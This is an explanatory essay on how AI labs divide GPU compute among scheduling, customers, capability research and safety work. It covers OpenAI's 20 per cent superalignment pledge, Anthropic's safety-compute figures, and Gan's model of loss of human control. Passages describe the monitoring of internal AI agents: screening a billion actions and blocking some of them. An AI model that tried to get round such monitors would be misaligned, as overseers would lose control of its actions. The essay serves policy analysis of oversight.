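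The rule is much simpler on most AI clusters. If GPUs are what every team needs most, a team's dominant share is its share of the GPUs, and the rule divides them equally, up to what each team requests. Managers can weight the shares by budget. Philly allotted CPUs and memory in proportion to the GPUs a job requested, so its scheduler had little besides GPUs to balance.

The guarantees depend on tasks being divisible, and a large training job isn't. Two teams that each need 1,024 GPUs get nothing useful from 750 apiece, so one has to wait and will envy the other. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that with indivisible tasks, no rule can at once stop users from gaining by lying, avoid waste and leave everyone at least as well off as an equal split would. Taking turns helps, but the length of each turn then matters.

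### Fairness in finishing times

Equal shares work best when jobs finish quickly, because the scheduler can correct an imbalance as soon as chips become free. *Themis* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) examined a company trace in which the median task ran for 3.75 hours. A team that arrived just after others had filled the cluster could wait much of the day for its equal share.

Themis, their scheduler, compares finishing times instead:

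$$\rho = \frac{\text{time to finish on the shared cluster}}{\text{time to finish alone on an equal part of it}}$$

Suppose four teams share 64 GPUs. One team could finish its experiments in ten days on 16 GPUs of its own, but on the shared cluster it needs 14 days, including time in the queue, so its $\rho$ is 1.4. A value above 1 means the team would have finished sooner on its own GPUs. Bad placement also raises $\rho$, since a job whose GPUs are far apart finishes later even if it has the right number of them.

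Themis lends GPUs for a limited time. When a loan ends, it offers those GPUs to the teams with the highest $\rho$. Each team's software bids by reporting what its $\rho$ would become with different sets of GPUs, and Themis picks the combination that improves the ratios most. It then withholds part of each winner's allocation, taking more from winners whose presence slows the others more, so that teams don't gain by exaggerating their bids.

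When Mahajan and colleagues replayed the company's workload, Themis was over 2.25 times as fair as the existing schedulers they tested and used the cluster 5 to 250 per cent more efficiently. But the workload had only 85 groups of jobs and needed about 50 GPUs on average. The ratio is also hard to apply to the largest runs. A run that needs 4,000 GPUs can't fit on a team's one-tenth share of a 10,000-GPU cluster, so there is no sensible finishing time on that share to use for comparison.

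### Scheduling by measured speed

Other schedulers measure how much each job gains from particular chips. Gavel, which researchers at Stanford and Microsoft presented in 2020, records each job's speed on every type of chip in the cluster. Suppose one job completes 10 steps a second on an old chip and 40 on a new one, while another completes 10 and 15. If they take equal turns on the new chip, they average 25 and 12.5 steps a second. If the first job always gets the new chip, it runs 60 per cent faster than it would taking turns, and the second runs 20 per cent slower. Gavel can work out either schedule, but managers still have to decide whether speeding up the first job is worth slowing down the second.

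Pollux, from 2021, also takes account of how much a model learns from each example. More GPUs usually process more examples between adjustments to the model, and each example then teaches it a little less. If doubling a job's GPUs raises its speed by 80 per cent but each example is worth 25 per cent less, learning speeds up by only 35 per cent:

$$1.80 \times 0.75 = 1.35$$

A job's extra GPUs might do more good in another job. Moving them works well for experiments that can change how many GPUs they use while they run. It is less useful for a very large training run planned around a fixed number of chips.

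### How busy the chips are

Published studies give very different figures for how well clusters use their GPUs, partly because they measure different things.

| Cluster | Measured | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Philly | Late 2017 | 52% | Time that assigned GPUs were doing any work |
| Two Meta research clusters | 2023–2024 | 83% and 85% | Cluster utilisation, probably the share of GPUs assigned to jobs |
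| Princeton research cluster | Autumn 2024 | 29% | Activity of the computing units inside the GPUs |

A cluster can look almost full by the Meta measure and half idle by Princeton's. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that a standard Nvidia tool reports 100 per cent utilisation for an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, even if only one of its 108 computing units is busy. They sampled activity inside 319 GPUs ten times a second over ten days and found that half of the jobs used less than 5 per cent of their GPU's computing units on average.

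The median wait for these underused chips was almost two hours for one GPU and two days for several. The scheduler assigned whole GPUs to jobs that needed only a small part of one, and nobody else could use the rest. Most users were scientists in fields such as chemistry, so the figures may not apply to an AI lab, but the same scheduling problem can arise anywhere.

Clusters for language models can reach much higher GPU utilisation on their largest jobs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) studied a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers, mostly further training of existing models, had a median GPU utilisation of 98.4 per cent. Small jobs spent most of their time below 20 per cent, probably because engineers tune a big run carefully before it starts, while a small job may be someone fixing a program line by line.

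At Meta, over 90 per cent of jobs used less than one server, and together they took under 10 per cent of GPU time. A lab that stopped running such small jobs would free few chips and might prevent the experiments that make its large runs worthwhile. It would be better to let several small jobs share a GPU.

Jobs that don't finish use a lot of compute as well. In Philly, the 31 per cent of jobs that failed or were stopped by their users took 55 per cent of GPU time. Some of that time was useful, since researchers should stop a job when they see that an idea isn't working. But many failures came from simple mistakes such as unreadable input files. Jeon and colleagues suggested trying each new job on a small pool of machines before running it on a large one. In the SAKURAONE cluster, most failures happened early, before the jobs had used much GPU time.

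### Lending chips between serving and research

A lab that lends its serving chips to researchers at night has to get them back quickly when customers return. *ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for such lending, notes that training jobs typically tolerate interruptions of minutes, while a model that serves customers has to be running again within seconds.

*Valve* (2026) reports results from a cluster of 8,054 GPUs that ran urgent requests and less urgent inference on the same chips. The system limited how long an urgent request waited for a chip and how often it interrupted the other work. Average utilisation rose by 34.6 per cent, which the paper equates to saving 2,170 GPUs. Mixing the two can therefore work at scale, but inference is easier to interrupt than training. An interrupted inference system has to redo one answer, whereas an interrupted training job may lose an hour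 of work on every chip it was using.

Small research jobs can stall under such an arrangement. If a job saves a checkpoint every hour but loses its chips to customer demand every 50 minutes, it makes no progress, even though its GPUs count as busy in the utilisation figures. Meta's two-hour rule prevents this, because a job with hourly checkpoints always saves some work before it has to stop. But a service that needs chips in seconds can't wait two hours for them. A lab can instead save checkpoints more often, or reserve some chips for research that serving can never reclaim.

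### How the rules fail

Any scheduling rule gives people reasons to work around it. One operator told Mahajan and colleagues that, without firm limits, there were "always individuals who would ignore the rules and dominate the capacity". Some frustrated groups bought their own hardware, which leaves fewer machines to share.

Quotas encourage hoarding. A team that expects to need its GPUs on Thursday may be reluctant to lend them on Monday, in case it can't get them back on time. It can keep them by submitting jobs that do nothing. At Princeton, jobs that ran for more than eight hours without using their GPUs at all took 2.15 per cent of reserved GPU time. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that accidents or abandoned plans could explain these jobs, but an outside observer can't tell either from hoarding.

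Slurm's fair-share rule discourages this to some extent. It charges for allocated time, so an idle reservation lowers a team's priority as much as a busy one. Rules that reward busy chips can backfire. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, mentions a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them about 80 per cent busy. Some users ran empty loops to reach the target.

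Priority labels stop being useful if teams can apply them without penalty. If "urgent" adds 5,000 points and fair share adds at most 1,000, a team that marks everything urgent goes ahead of everyone else. Other teams soon do the same, and a real emergency no longer stands out. Managers can discourage this by counting urgent hours double. A team with a 20 per cent share that used exactly 20 per cent of the cluster, all of it urgent, would then have a third of the total counted use. Its fair-share factor would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31, so it would have a reason to save the label for jobs that need it.

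Users' time limits are unreliable even when nobody is cheating. At Princeton, only about 20 per cent of jobs had a time limit within a factor of two of their actual running time. People who ask for too much time wait longer, because the scheduler has to find a longer gap, while those who ask for too little may lose their work. A third of the Princeton jobs ran until the limit stopped them. A scheduler that fills gaps before a large run needs better estimates than users provide, so Arnold predicts running times itself.

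Priority can also increase the damage from a fault. At Meta, large jobs usually had high priority, so when one failed and restarted, it could push out many smaller ones. One job with 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times and caused 548 preemptions. Kokolis and colleagues estimated that such preemptions accounted for 16 per cent of the useful work lost to hardware failures on the larger cluster. A limit on automatic restarts would have prevented much of the disruption from the 1,024-GPU job, but the job would then have sat idle until an engineer looked at it.

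## Setting compute aside for safety work

Safety research seldom brings in revenue within the quarter, so its compute is easy to cut when customers need more chips. A lab can protect this research by promising it a fixed amount of compute in advance. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. Within a year, people who knew the safety team's work said OpenAI had not kept the promise.

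### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

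The team needed a lot of compute for its plan. It hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run that system on a vast scale. The team also meant to train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its methods would catch them. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

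Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote on X that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, its quarterly compute budget never came close to 20 per cent. They also said that executives routinely refused the team's requests for flex compute, OpenAI's name for capacity beyond a team's budget. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

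Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source disputed this timing, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the boardroom fight can't explain the whole shortage, and OpenAI may never have planned its budgets around the pledge.

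The sources were anonymous and may have had grievances. But they had a reason to stay quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. Older chips are slower, so the team's share of computing power was even smaller. If it had 2 per cent of the chips, and each was a third as fast as OpenAI's average chip, it had about 0.7 per cent of the computing power. Some old chips also have too little memory for experiments on the newest models.

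OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions in 2024. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that relied heavily on testing models under development. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm so they would not be cut off from other work. The move may have brought them closer to the people who divide the compute, but it also made the pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single team whose budget an outsider could ask about.

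Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". It said it was still upholding the commitment, but gave no amounts.

OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute, which partly supports its account. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as additional. If OpenAI counts that work towards the 20 per cent, its commitment is weaker than the one it announced.

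### How much the wording allowed

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings give very different amounts when a lab's compute is growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year. The table shows how much compute safety work would receive under each reading, with its share of that year's total in brackets.

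| Year | OpenAI's total | 20% of the 2023 amount, spread evenly | 20% of the 2023 amount, mostly in year 4 | 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.19%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
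| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

Safety gets 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the most generous reading, but they are easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left them out of its summary, and its headline put the amount at a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

Tripling is close to what happened at OpenAI, where the power drawn by its data centres roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to keep growing faster than the world's in 2026, but thought growth might slow once the top labs were using most of the available chips. Until growth slows, a promise based on a past year's compute loses most of its value within two or three years.

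The word "secured" is also ambiguous. It could mean only chips that were already running, or it could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not received. If OpenAI had 100 units running and 200 on order, the second meaning would triple the pledge.

It is therefore hard to prove that OpenAI has broken its promise. The four years run until July 2027. Even if the team received only 1 or 2 per cent while it existed, OpenAI could keep the promise on its narrowest reading by giving safety work all 20 units in the last year, which would take less than 1 per cent of that year's compute. But this would make little sense as a research plan, because OpenAI had set out to solve the main technical problems of superintelligence alignment within those four years, and experiments in the final year can't inform the work of the first three.

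### Anthropic's measurement of July 2026

Anthropic has published a more precise figure, but it covers only one week. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for labs to track, including how they allocate compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also explained its methods so that other labs could use them.

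Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute for safety work, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The measurement covered 13 to 20 July. According to Infobae, safety work included alignment, tests of models' behaviour, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Safety's share was 12 per cent where AI agents directed the research.

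The difference between 6 and 12 per cent means that research directed by people gave less than 6 per cent of its compute to safety. How much less depends on how much compute the agents directed. If it was a quarter of the total, for example, the share in research directed by people was 4 per cent:

$$0.25 \times 12\% + 0.75 \times 4\% = 6\%$$

A quarter is only an illustration. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. But that is a share of the work rather than of the compute, and an hour of work can use one chip or 10,000. Large training runs may explain much of the gap. If people direct most of these runs, a few of them would add a great deal to the compute that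 people direct and almost nothing to the compute used for safety.

Readers can also easily mistake a share of research and development compute for a share of all compute. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring. The figure covered only research and development compute, and the safety work included alignment and interpretability research.

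According to Anthropic's October stock-market filing, training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the company divided its chips the same way in July, safety work received about 4 per cent of the total. Six per cent of research and development spending in the first half of the year would be about $360 million.

One week may also be unusual, so an average over a quarter would be much more informative. Suppose safety researchers always use six units of compute, while all research and development, including safety, uses 60 units in a quiet week and 120 during a big training run. Safety's share would drop from 10 per cent to 5 when the run started, even though the safety researchers were using as much compute as before.

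Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training very large models, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that the lab is neglecting safety. It also called its figures conservative, because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. Anthropic calculated the figures itself, but it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor them.

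### Deciding what counts as safety research

Much research makes models both safer and more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists this method as an alignment technique, and the method also helped turn language models into popular products.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule than Anthropic's. They would count compute as capability research if it made models any more capable, even if it also made them safer. They admit that the boundary is hard to define. They mainly want to prevent a lab from making large capability gains with compute it has labelled as something else.

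Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research. Four go to work that only improves safety, six to work that mostly improves safety, ten to work that improves safety and capability equally, and 80 to capability research. Dean and Larsen's rule gives a safety share of about 4 per cent. Anthropic's would presumably give 10 per cent, and a lab that counted everything with some safety benefit could claim 20 per cent. A lab could honestly report any of these figures, so comparisons between labs are useful only if they use the same rule.

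Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. If a pledge to set aside compute for safety research doesn't define that term, a lab could count both kinds of project toward it.

### Evaluations, classifiers and monitors

Labs also use compute for safety work other than research. They test finished models, check customers' requests for misuse and monitor their own AI agents. The need for each grows for a different reason.

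| Use | What the compute does | What makes the need grow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Runs experiments, including training models with deliberate flaws | New questions and larger models |
| Evaluations | Tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour | More models and longer tests |
| Misuse classifiers | Check customers' requests and the model's answers | More customers |
| Agent monitoring | Checks the actions of AI agents inside the lab | More agents |

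In August 2026, Anthropic screened over a billion actions by AI agents on its main internal platform, checking each one before the agent carried it out. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. The company blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A separate system reviews records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for closer analysis, as Infobae reports.

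A lab can't postpone screening its agents' actions during a shortage the way it can postpone an experiment. If it cuts the compute for screening, its agents have to wait longer for approval or act without it. It is safer to save compute by running fewer agents, which also reduces the need for monitoring. Misuse classifiers also have more work as usage grows, because a lab that serves more customers has to check more requests.

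A minimum for "safety" as a whole can fail to protect research. In Dean and Larsen's example of how a lab might report its compute, 4 per cent goes to misuse classifiers and 4 per cent to safety research that does little to advance capabilities. Suppose customer traffic grows until the classifiers need 8 per cent, and the lab cuts the research to 2 per cent. The combined safety share would rise from 8 to 10 per cent even though the share for research had halved. A lab should therefore set a minimum for research alone and count classifiers and monitors as part of the compute needed to run its products and agents.

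Evaluations are harder to classify. Testing a new model just before release is part of releasing it, while developing a better test is research. Anthropic included evaluation tests in its 6 per cent, so the share that went to research alone may have been lower. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capability work takes 4 per cent of the lab's compute and capability research takes another 64 per cent, so non-capability work is about 6 per cent of research and development. That happens to match Anthropic's figure, but the example is only an illustration and uses the stricter rule.

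### Proposed minimum shares

Several people have proposed much higher shares. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for about a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. A budget includes salaries as well as compute, so a lab could meet such a target by hiring safety researchers without giving them enough chips.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, suggests a law requiring labs to use at least 25 per cent of their compute for safety research or donate that share to safety nonprofits. Labs would also have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. The main purpose is to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

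These percentages are shares of all of a lab's compute, while Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of research and development compute. Safety would get 25 of the 30 percentage points that didn't serve customers, or 83 per cent of them. To reach 25 per cent of total compute, a lab at Anthropic's level would have to increase safety's share about sixfold, from roughly 4 per cent.

The group doesn't expect regulators to distinguish safety research from capability research, because labs know far more about their own projects and most projects mix the two. It proposes that labs publish the results of everything they run on the safety compute, along with most of the code. A lab that used this compute for capability research would then pay for all of the work itself but share the benefit with its competitors.

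The group acknowledges that a lab won't want to use its best code in experiments it has to publish, so the research may apply less well to its most advanced models. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that would reveal how a model is built. The group would also start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, which would do little harm even if labs effectively used it all for capabilities. It would raise the minimum only if the arrangement produced useful safety work.

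Safety research would still advance capabilities somewhat. In its projections, the group assumes that safety research with 25 per cent of a lab's compute would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 per cent for capability research. Since capability research would have only 5 per cent, this would effectively double its compute. The group did not measure this benefit, and without a better estimate nobody can say how much the policy would slow a lab down.

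A less drastic proposal ties the minimum to how capable models are. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November, measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Labs would commit to devoting 25 per cent of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, according to the post.

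The 25 per cent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. The post also assumes, as a simplification, that every five points on the index double the danger. It puts the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at \$3 billion to \$6 billion. A rise from 169 to 205 points is a little over seven doublings:

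$$2^{(205-169)/5} \approx 147$$

Multiplying by 147 gives damage of roughly \$440 billion to \$880 billion. That range includes \$700 billion, the post's figure for the Chernobyl disaster.

This calculation is too weak to support a particular number. The post calls the doubling rule inaccurate, and one hack is a poor basis for predicting the next. The nuclear comparison is also flawed. Safety makes up a quarter of a plant's cost because regulators require particular safety equipment, not because anyone decided that spending a quarter would make the plant safe.

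The trigger is the proposal's better idea, because a lab may find it easier to accept a large commitment that begins later, and the commitment would take effect as the models became more dangerous. But a trigger of 205 points may be late. The post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at almost everything at 210 points, and its author concedes that 25 per cent would be far too little by then. The author defends the proposal as something labs might accept and as a precedent for stronger rules.

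*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. None of the accord's four commitments sets a minimum share of compute for safety.

### Whether more compute makes models safer

A compute share measures how much compute a lab devotes to safety work, and a lab can devote a lot without making its models any safer. One good idea in interpretability might need only a skilled researcher and a few dozen chips. If a lab's safety researchers can make good use of five units of compute and the law requires the lab to give them 25, they may use the rest on repeated experiments or on models larger than they need. The lab would then meet its target, but the extra 20 units would do little good.

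Too little compute can also hold back good research. Kahn's sources said that it kept the team at OpenAI from running ambitious projects. The AI Futures Project adds that some safety methods need a lot of compute, to run experiments or to monitor models more thoroughly while people use them.

Automation may strengthen the case for giving safety work more compute. When people do the research, extra chips help only until the researchers run out of time to use them. If AI agents can do good safety research on their own, a lab can get more research just by adding chips, as OpenAI's 2023 plan assumed. Safety's higher share of agent-directed research at Anthropic fits this possibility, but the figure covers only one week and doesn't show whether the agents' work was useful.

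The AI Futures Project would prefer rules that target risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how much danger each lab's work posed, and the lab would have to stay below a limit. This would reward a lab for choosing a safer design, which setting aside a share of compute for safety work doesn't. But assessors could disagree widely about the risk, and companies would press them for lower estimates. Auditors measuring a compute share should get similar answers if they use the same definition.

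There is therefore a good case for a modest minimum, which would stop a lab from moving all its safety compute to a product whenever one becomes popular. The evidence for 25 per cent, or any other high figure, is much weaker. A lab could start near its current share and raise it when researchers have specific, worthwhile experiments they can't run without more compute. It should also report the amount of compute, because the share alone can mislead when a lab is growing. If total compute triples while safety's share falls from 6 per cent to 3, safety researchers still have 50 per cent more compute than before.

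### Writing a pledge that others can check

OpenAI's pledge was so vague that the company could claim to be keeping it while its safety team went short of compute. The table compares the pledge's wording with terms a lab could adopt. The 8 per cent figure is only an example.

| What to state | OpenAI in 2023 | Terms that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Compute "secured to date" | All compute used for research and development that quarter, including on rented chips |
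| Period | "Over the next four years" | At least 8 per cent in every quarter of 2027 |
| Chip type | Not stated | H100-equivalent hours, with at least half on the newest generation in use for research |
| Definition | Superintelligence alignment | Safety research only; classifiers, monitoring and release tests don't count, nor does work that advances capability equally |
| Priority in a shortage | Not stated | Other work can't preempt safety jobs below the minimum; only the board can suspend it, for up to 30 days |
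| Who verifies | Not stated | An outside auditor with access to usage records and project descriptions |

The minimum should be measured in hours that the safety team's jobs actually ran. A team with a quota of 1,000 chips may still get little done if the scheduler keeps stopping its jobs to run more urgent ones. The pledge should also count any flexible capacity the team already relies on.

Some weeks the safety team will have nothing useful to run. The pledge could let the team lend its chips to other teams and reclaim the same number of hours later in the year, so that it has no reason to run pointless jobs. The same rule could cover emergencies, with the lab returning any hours it takes while the pledge is suspended. The board would then have less reason to keep extending the suspension, because each extension would add to the hours the lab had to return.

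The auditor needs to see more than a total, because a lab can relabel a capability project as safety research without changing how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish their compute allocation about every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects picked by an independent random draw that favors projects that used more compute. They also want labs to publish these figures where false statements carry a penalty, such as in financial reports.

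## Deciding whether customers or capability research should give way

When all of a lab's chips are in use, extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Several proposals from 2026 would take it from capability research, because their supporters already want to slow the growth of AI capabilities, an approach they call pacing.

### Proposals to move compute

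In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He wanted labs to use the extra time for safety research and to let outside evaluators work inside the labs.

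The AI Futures Project would reserve minimum shares of a lab's compute for customers and safety, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. It would also limit which models a lab may use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

Dean and Larsen illustrate a milder cut, in which capability research falls from 66 per cent of compute to 20. The capability share counts customer traffic that the lab later uses for training, which makes up two points of the 66, so a lab couldn't escape the limit by learning from its customers' conversations. Customers' share rises from about 20 per cent to 51, so most of the compute taken from capability research goes to them rather than to safety research.

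The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A lab that passed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff from that work to serving customers and building applications, or to research that makes models safer or helps society withstand their misuse. The plan wouldn't slow research before a threshold was passed. IFP doesn't say where the thresholds should be, which is the hardest part of the plan.

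### How Gan's model works

None of these proposals shows that capability research is the best source of extra safety compute. In the preprint *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether taking compute from capability research or from customers removes more risk for each unit of service that customers lose.

His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. A lab divides its compute among capability research ($x$), safety research ($s$) and customers ($i$):

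$$x + s + i = 1$$

Capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at this pace:

$$\text{pace} = \phi(F) \times (xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

$K$ is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold because better models help build their successors. The exponent $\varepsilon$ determines how strongly the pace responds to compute, and Gan sets it at one half. His reference case covers 18 months and gives 50 per cent of compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers.

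Suppose the lab cuts capability research from 50 per cent to 20. Other things equal, the pace falls to 63 per cent of what it was:

$$\left(\frac{20}{50}\right)^{0.5} \approx 0.63$$

A 60 per cent cut in compute therefore slows research by only 37 per cent. With a fixed stock of chips, the period would last about 28 months instead of 18. But total compute keeps growing, so the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. If $m$ is the pace relative to the reference case, Gan's equations give:

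$$\text{months to finish} = 12 \times \log_2\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{m}\right)$$

For $m = 0.63$ the answer is about 23.5 months, a delay of five and a half.

### Risk, the service budget and the deadline

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that this happens if it hasn't happened yet:

$$\text{hazard} = \left[h(F) + k(F) \times \text{pace}\right] \times e^{-S}$$

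The first term, $h(F)$, is the risk from each month spent at a given level of capability, since a model in use has repeated chances to cause harm. The second is the risk from each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Slower research increases the first risk by adding months of exposure. It doesn't change the total of the second, which depends on how far capability rises rather than how quickly.

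Both kinds fall as the lab gains safety knowledge, $S$. If safety research keeps its 5 per cent share, this knowledge halves the hazard about every eight months. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so tripling the share speeds up total learning by only about 37 per cent.

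A regulator tries to minimise the total risk within two limits, a service budget and a deadline. The service budget caps how much service customers may lose, in the main case at 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The measure of service includes model quality as well as compute, so customers also lose when a better model arrives late. The deadline is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab.

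Gan assumed the risks rather than estimating them. He took a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project, and repeated the calculations with 25 per cent. He set the benefit of safety knowledge so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 per cent to 40 per cent, also from that example. The results depend on these assumptions and aren't evidence of whether the danger is real.

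### Which source costs customers less

If all the extra safety compute comes from the customers' share, the budget allows safety's share to rise from 5 per cent to 14.8 per cent, while the customers' share falls from 45 per cent to 35.2 per cent. Gan then asks where the next percentage point for safety should come from.

Moving a point of compute from capability research to safety work reduces the hazard by 25 per cent more than moving a point from customers. Either move allows the same extra safety work, but slower research also gives the lab more time to learn before each new capability arrives. However, each point taken from research causes a delay of about three days, which also postpones whatever customers will gain at the end of the takeoff period.

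At that stage the lab no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers can use all of those chips, the customer share rises to 95 per cent, and even a short delay is expensive. If the chips are unsuited to serving customers, the customer share returns to 45 per cent, and a delay mainly postpones better models.

| Customers' share after the takeoff period | Hazard removed per unit of service lost, if customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
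|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute for extra safety work when customers would end up with a 63.5 per cent share, which Gan calls the funding threshold. If customers would get more than that, the compute for this work should come from them now. If they would get less, some should also come from capability research.

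The threshold comes from the increase in services at the end of the period. Gan values services by the square root of customers' compute, so a rise from 35.2 per cent to 95 is worth:

$$\sqrt{\frac{95}{35.2}} - 1 \approx 64\%$$

Raising customers' share of compute to 45 per cent would give them only 13 per cent more services. Breaking even would take a 34 per cent increase, which would require a 63.5 per cent share.

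Anthropic's stock-market filing gives some support to both cases. The company treats its compute as a single pool, but warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

A more basic reason to doubt the 95 per cent case is that it requires the lab to stop capability research once its models outperform top experts. A company with ambitious rivals might keep those chips for research. Customers' share would then stay low, and the threshold would favour taking compute from research now. Gan considers a similar case and objects that it wastes compute because capability has already reached its maximum in his model, though a real lab might not accept that there is a maximum.

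### Why the threshold moves

The 63.5 per cent threshold is sensitive to several assumptions. A higher threshold makes capability research the better source of compute in more cases. If it is above 95 per cent, the compute should come from research no matter how much customers could use, because the other 5 per cent goes to safety.

| Change to the main case | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Losing one point delays research less |
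| It starts with 35% | 46.6% | Losing one point delays research more |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Time helps safety more than chips do |
| Extra service loses value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% | Each further cut hurts customers more |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% | Customers have little compute left to give |
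| The takeoff period lasts 9 or 36 months | About 61% | Longer delays and larger service losses nearly cancel out |

The decision depends most on the value of extra service, which is partly a matter of whose losses one chooses to count. Gan mentions evidence that in the short run, demand for tokens rises only slightly faster than prices fall. In his model, this means the value of extra service declines very quickly, which strongly favours taking compute from research. He doesn't treat the evidence as conclusive, because customers may respond more to prices over several years.

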